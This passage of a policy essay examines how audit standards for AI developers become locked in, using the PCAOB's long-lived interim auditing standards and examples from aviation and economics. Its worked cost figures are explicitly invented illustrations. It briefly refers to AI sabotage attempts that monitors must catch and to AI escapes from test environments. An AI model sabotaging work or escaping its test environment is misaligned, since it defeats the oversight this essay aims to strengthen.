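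Something similar could happen with frontier AI frameworks. If one of Alder's models harms people and they sue, the company's lawyers will present its published framework and a clean audit report in court. The ruling about the tugboats without radios lets a judge find a whole industry's practice too lax. But a judge who knows little about AI may find it easier to accept the report, and after a few such rulings Alder's lawyers would advise against changing the framework.

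### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think inferior standards rarely survive if replacing them would pay. They began with evidence David had cited, US Navy trials from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found that the trials were badly controlled and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage large enough to justify retraining.

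*Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) argues that a better standard gives somebody an opportunity to make money. Its owner can persuade users to switch by offering free training, discounting the first year or promising refunds. If nobody manages to persuade them, the old standard may be good enough once the cost of switching is included. The paper accepts that people sometimes regret an early choice, but it calls the choice an economic failure only if they could have known better at the time and could have done something about it at a price worth paying.

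This objection is strong for voluntary standards, because a company that wants to prove its AI agent is safe can choose between SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and a better certificate could win customers from both. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) favour private AI standards partly because several can compete and people can learn which works best. They accept that industry can capture such standards, but think good institutional design can limit the problem. But competition improves a standard only if buyers care about what it measures, and many buyers of SOC 2 reports don't.

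The objection is much weaker for a standard that the law requires. Alder can't replace the state's audit with a better one. It can add a better one, but then it pays for both. Someone who invents a better rule can't sell it to Alder's customers and has to persuade a legislature or a supervisor, usually against opposition from firms that have already paid to comply with the old rule. States do compete to some extent, and a state with a stricter audit could show the others that it works. New York had the chance to do this with the RAISE Act but replaced its own draft with California's text.

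Liebowitz and Margolis's question about cost still applies to a compulsory standard, because age alone doesn't prove that a standard needs replacing.

### Twenty-three years of temporary standards

US auditors of listed companies have worked under "interim" standards since 2003. Before then, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the rules for its own members. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave the job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, oversees the PCAOB. In his August 2024 *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*, SEC chair Gary Gensler recalled that the standard-setters and audit firms had been "too clubby".

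The new board needed rules almost at once, so in April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's standards as they stood on the 16th of that month, through five rules on auditing, attestation, quality control, ethics and independence. In its release, reprinted in AICPA (2004), the board gave the reason as "continuity and certainty". It promised to review each standard and decide whether to keep, change or repeal it, and added a T to each rule's number to show that the rule was temporary. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of Interim Auditing Standards*, board member Daniel Goelzer described the standards as "written in disappearing ink". He also said that nobody could have reviewed them properly in the board's first three and a half months, which seems fair.

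The law made it much easier to adopt the old standards than to replace them. The board could adopt existing text without the usual rulemaking, but new text had to go through the full process and then get the SEC's approval. In March 2003 the SEC (2003) told the AICPA that the interim set would exclude any draft the AICPA hadn't adopted by the cut-off date, then expected to be 26 April. OSHA's chemical limits had also been easier to adopt than to replace.

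The PCAOB wrote some new standards, including eight on how auditors assess risk, which it adopted in 2010. But most of the old ones were still in place in 2015, when the board deleted the temporary label (the "T" and the word "Interim") from its rule on auditing standards. The rule still required auditors to follow the AICPA's text of 16 April 2003 wherever the board hadn't changed it.

When Gensler arrived at the SEC in 2021, 42 of the 49 interim standards were still in use. The AICPA had meanwhile updated many of its own standards for audits of private companies, so auditors of listed companies were using text that the AICPA had written and since replaced. One such standard, on whether a company is likely to stay in business, dates from 1989.

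Erica Williams made updating the old standards a priority after becoming chair of the PCAOB in 2022. In *PCAOB Chair Williams Remarks on 20th Anniversary of Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, she said that "far too many" of them remained unchanged and announced projects covering more than half of those. By the time she left in July 2025, the PCAOB had completed seven projects affecting 24 rules and standards. One project replaced a group of interim standards on auditors' general responsibilities (Federal Register, 2024).

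Replacing a single standard could take years. The PCAOB published its first ideas for a new standard on quality control, which is how an audit firm checks its own work, in 2019. It followed with a proposal in 2022 and a final standard, QC 1000, in May 2024 (Federal Register). In August 2025 it postponed the start to 15 December 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In September 2026, before QC 1000 had taken effect, the board softened it to reduce costs (PCAOB, 2026). Among other changes, it removed a requirement for an external check on the quality control system and cut the time firms must keep the system's records from seven years to five. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November. According to the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standards*, the remaining quality control standards from 2003 will lapse on the day QC 1000 starts, about seven years after the board began work on replacing them.

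Other projects stopped when the board's leaders changed. After Donald Trump's election, the board set aside several that audit firms had criticised, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026). In May 2026, the new leaders dropped nearly all the rest, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported.

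In November 2026 the remaining interim standards were still in effect "substantially in the form adopted", according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Staff were planning to revise the ones on fraud, illegal acts and going concern, and hoped to have a proposal on auditors' independence ready in early 2027. The number left can't be found by subtracting Williams's 24 from Gensler's 42, because the 24 include rules as well as standards. The ethics rule still has the T in its number, and the version that takes effect on 15 December refers auditors to AICPA rulings as they stood on 16 April 2003, according to the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards (Amended)*.

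Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, complained that the board was moving too fast, issuing new standards without enough regard for economic analysis or for how firms would put them into practice. The late changes to QC 1000 give that complaint some support, although the new leaders may have just wanted a weaker standard. Gensler said that many of the old standards had inherent flaws, but the age and number of those standards don't show how many bad audits they caused.

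The PCAOB was right to borrow the AICPA's standards in 2003, because auditors would otherwise have had no rules. But it should have set a deadline for the review it promised. Without one, the old standards stayed in force whenever the board was busy, divided or under new management.

### When replacement pays

A small invented example shows how delay can turn a bad choice into one that isn't worth correcting. A supervisor has adopted the minutes rule for ten AI developers. A stricter rule, under which someone has to answer each objection to a release, would prevent $5 million of harm a year. To switch, the supervisor would have to pay for or impose two costs:

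- retraining 200 auditors for ten days each, at $1,500 a day: $3 million
- rebuilding the records at ten developers, at $1.7 million each: $17 million

The switch costs $20 million and brings $5 million in benefits a year, so it pays for itself in four years. If changes in technology make both rules useless after ten years, switching today brings $50 million in benefits, a net gain of $30 million.

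If the supervisor waits five years, only $25 million of benefits remain. By then, the cost of switching will have grown 10% a year, from $20 million to $32.2 million, because more auditors will have learned the old rule and developers will have built more systems around it. The switch would therefore lose $7.2 million.

| Assumption about the yearly benefit | Net result of switching now | Net result of switching in five years |
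|---|---|---|
| Stays at $5 million | Gain of $30.0 million | Loss of $7.2 million |
| Grows by 10% a year, like the cost | Gain of $59.7 million | Gain of $17.0 million |

In the first row, a supervisor who calculated honestly in year five would keep the minutes rule. Liebowitz and Margolis would agree, and they would be right on these figures. But the supervisor could have gained the $30 million by acting earlier.

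The second row may fit AI better, since a weak rule does more harm as more people use the models. Switching still pays after a five-year delay, though the delay costs $42.7 million. Estimates of the benefit will always be disputable, and switching would never pay if the benefit were below $2 million a year and didn't grow.

Developers bear 85% of the cost of switching today, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Developers therefore have reason to oppose the switch in either year, even when the total gain is large.

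### Expiry dates

If each interim standard had expired after, say, eight years, the PCAOB would have had to decide what to do with all 49 by 2011. Australia has a similar rule for most federal regulations, which lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them.

An official with many expiring rules to review may renew them all without reading them. Worse, opponents of a rule can defeat it by doing nothing. If the fraud standard had been due to expire in 2026, the PCAOB's new leaders could have let it lapse when they cleared the agenda.

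The drafters can reduce that risk by specifying what happens if nobody acts. They could write into the minutes rule that the stricter rule about answering objections will replace it unless the supervisor adopts something else by 1 January 2031. Developers who dislike the stricter rule would then have a reason to help finish a better one on time. The supervisor would need to pilot the stricter rule first, because it might come into force.

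A compulsory review is a milder version. The PCAOB plans another review of "critical audit matters", the difficult judgements that auditors must describe in their reports, because people disagree about how useful the descriptions are. A review can produce evidence for a change, but the old text stays in place if nobody acts on that evidence.

### Records that firms don't keep yet

If a supervisor can ask only for existing records, its standards will stay limited to what those records cover. US aviation regulators instead required airlines to record new data. In 1958, they first required flight data recorders on large, high-flying airliners, and these logged five measurements, including altitude and airspeed. Investigators kept finding accidents they couldn't explain with five measurements, and in 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required up to 88 on newly built planes.

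For AI developers, the first additions could be records that California and New York don't require: tests that a firm ran but didn't report, objections to a release, and near misses. Logging 200 near misses a year, at half an hour each, would take 100 hours of staff time, which is little time for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

An open-ended power to require new records is harder to defend. Officials might keep asking for more records, a central store of failed safety tests would attract thieves, and staff might write the new records to please the auditor. The law could require the supervisor to state the purpose of each new record and to drop the requirement if no auditor has used the record in three years.

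### Criteria tied to outcomes

An audit standard can last through several generations of software if it requires a result, such as a firm's monitoring catching at least 95% of the sabotage attempts that auditors plant. A standard that requires firms to use monitoring software from an approved list will be out of date as soon as better software appears. Mueller and Yoo describe the same trade-off, in which detailed specifications give developers clear guidance but go out of date sooner.

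As with banks' risk models, outcome criteria work only for events that happen often enough to be counted. A supervisor therefore needs outcome criteria for frequent events, such as missed sabotage attempts, and some procedural rules for rare ones.

Someone also has to set the 95% figure, and it too can go out of date. If every developer catches 99% after two years, the criterion no longer separates good monitoring from bad. But this is easy to see in the results, and the supervisor can raise the number without asking anyone to build a new system.

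### Planted faults

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government teams had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Counts of seized weapons could not have revealed those misses.

Mock release files can still show when a standard needs revision after a pilot is over. Suppose a supervisor gives auditors 40 sets of these files, each with one fault. Twenty have a fault the standard tells auditors to look for, such as a missing test result, and the other 20 have one it doesn't mention, such as a safety test that staff ran on an older version of the model.

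If the auditors find 18 faults of the first kind and 5 of the second, they are following the standard well, but the standard has a gap. The supervisor should then add a criterion, because more training would achieve little. If they find only 8 of the first kind, the auditors or their working methods need attention before anyone rewrites the standard. A fault involving a supplier might have exposed the gap in QSIT during its pilot.

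Supervisors can plant only the faults they think of, and experienced auditors may learn to recognise the planted ones. Supervisors could ask developers for ideas for new faults each year, since the developers' engineers know best how a model's records can mislead.

### Reviews after an incident

After an accident, a standard-setter learns most by asking whether the firm would have passed its audit the week before. If it would have failed, the standard covered the problem but nobody enforced it. If it would have passed, either the auditor missed the problem or the standard didn't cover it.

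The supervisor could be required to publish its answer within a fixed time. US aviation offers a model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but isn't responsible for the rules. It sends its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must reply within 90 days but doesn't have to accept them. An AI supervisor that wrote the audit standard would also benefit from a separate investigator, because it might be reluctant to find fault with its own text.

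Accidents are a poor guide to which risks are likely, though. After the escapes from test environments in July 2026, a supervisor might write ten new criteria about test environments and none about theft of model weights, because no theft had made the news. Rules written after accidents also tend to accumulate, because few officials want to be responsible for removing a safeguard. Supervisors would get a more balanced picture if they also reviewed near misses, provided the law required firms to record them.

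### The cost of changing too often

Even a good revision to a standard costs money. In FEI Daily's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment*, a committee of corporate finance executives asked for "more consistent and durable standards" and at least 60 days to comment on proposals. Small audit firms may suffer most, since they spread the cost of retraining over fewer clients.

The earlier example can give a rough idea of how often to revise. Assume that a new standard fits perfectly in its first year, and that the harm it fails to prevent then grows by $5 million each year as the technology changes. If the supervisor revises every n years and each revision costs C million dollars, the average yearly cost is:

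C ÷ n + 2.5 × (n − 1)

| Years between revisions | Yearly cost if a revision costs $20 million | Yearly cost if a revision costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $12.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 3 | $11.7 million | $5.7 million |
| 5 | $14.0 million | $10.4 million |
| 10 | $24.5 million | $22.7 million |

Revising a standard every year is best when revisions are cheap. When they are expensive, the best interval is three years, and revising every year costs nearly as much as waiting ten. Drafters can save money by separating the parts of a standard that cost little to change, such as deadlines, pass marks and the list of tests, from those that force firms to rebuild their records. The supervisor could then update the first group every year and the second every three years.

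Auditors have to keep up as well. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues describe public bodies' resources as inflexible and those of auditors chosen by the audited firm as flexible, but they note that such auditors have an incentive to be lenient. A supervisor that does its own inspections may need to either revise standards less often or hire more people.

Frequent change also makes results harder to compare, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index found when it replaced its indicators. A supervisor can avoid most of this problem by tracking the same few measures for ten years, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that each developer's monitoring misses, while everything else changes.
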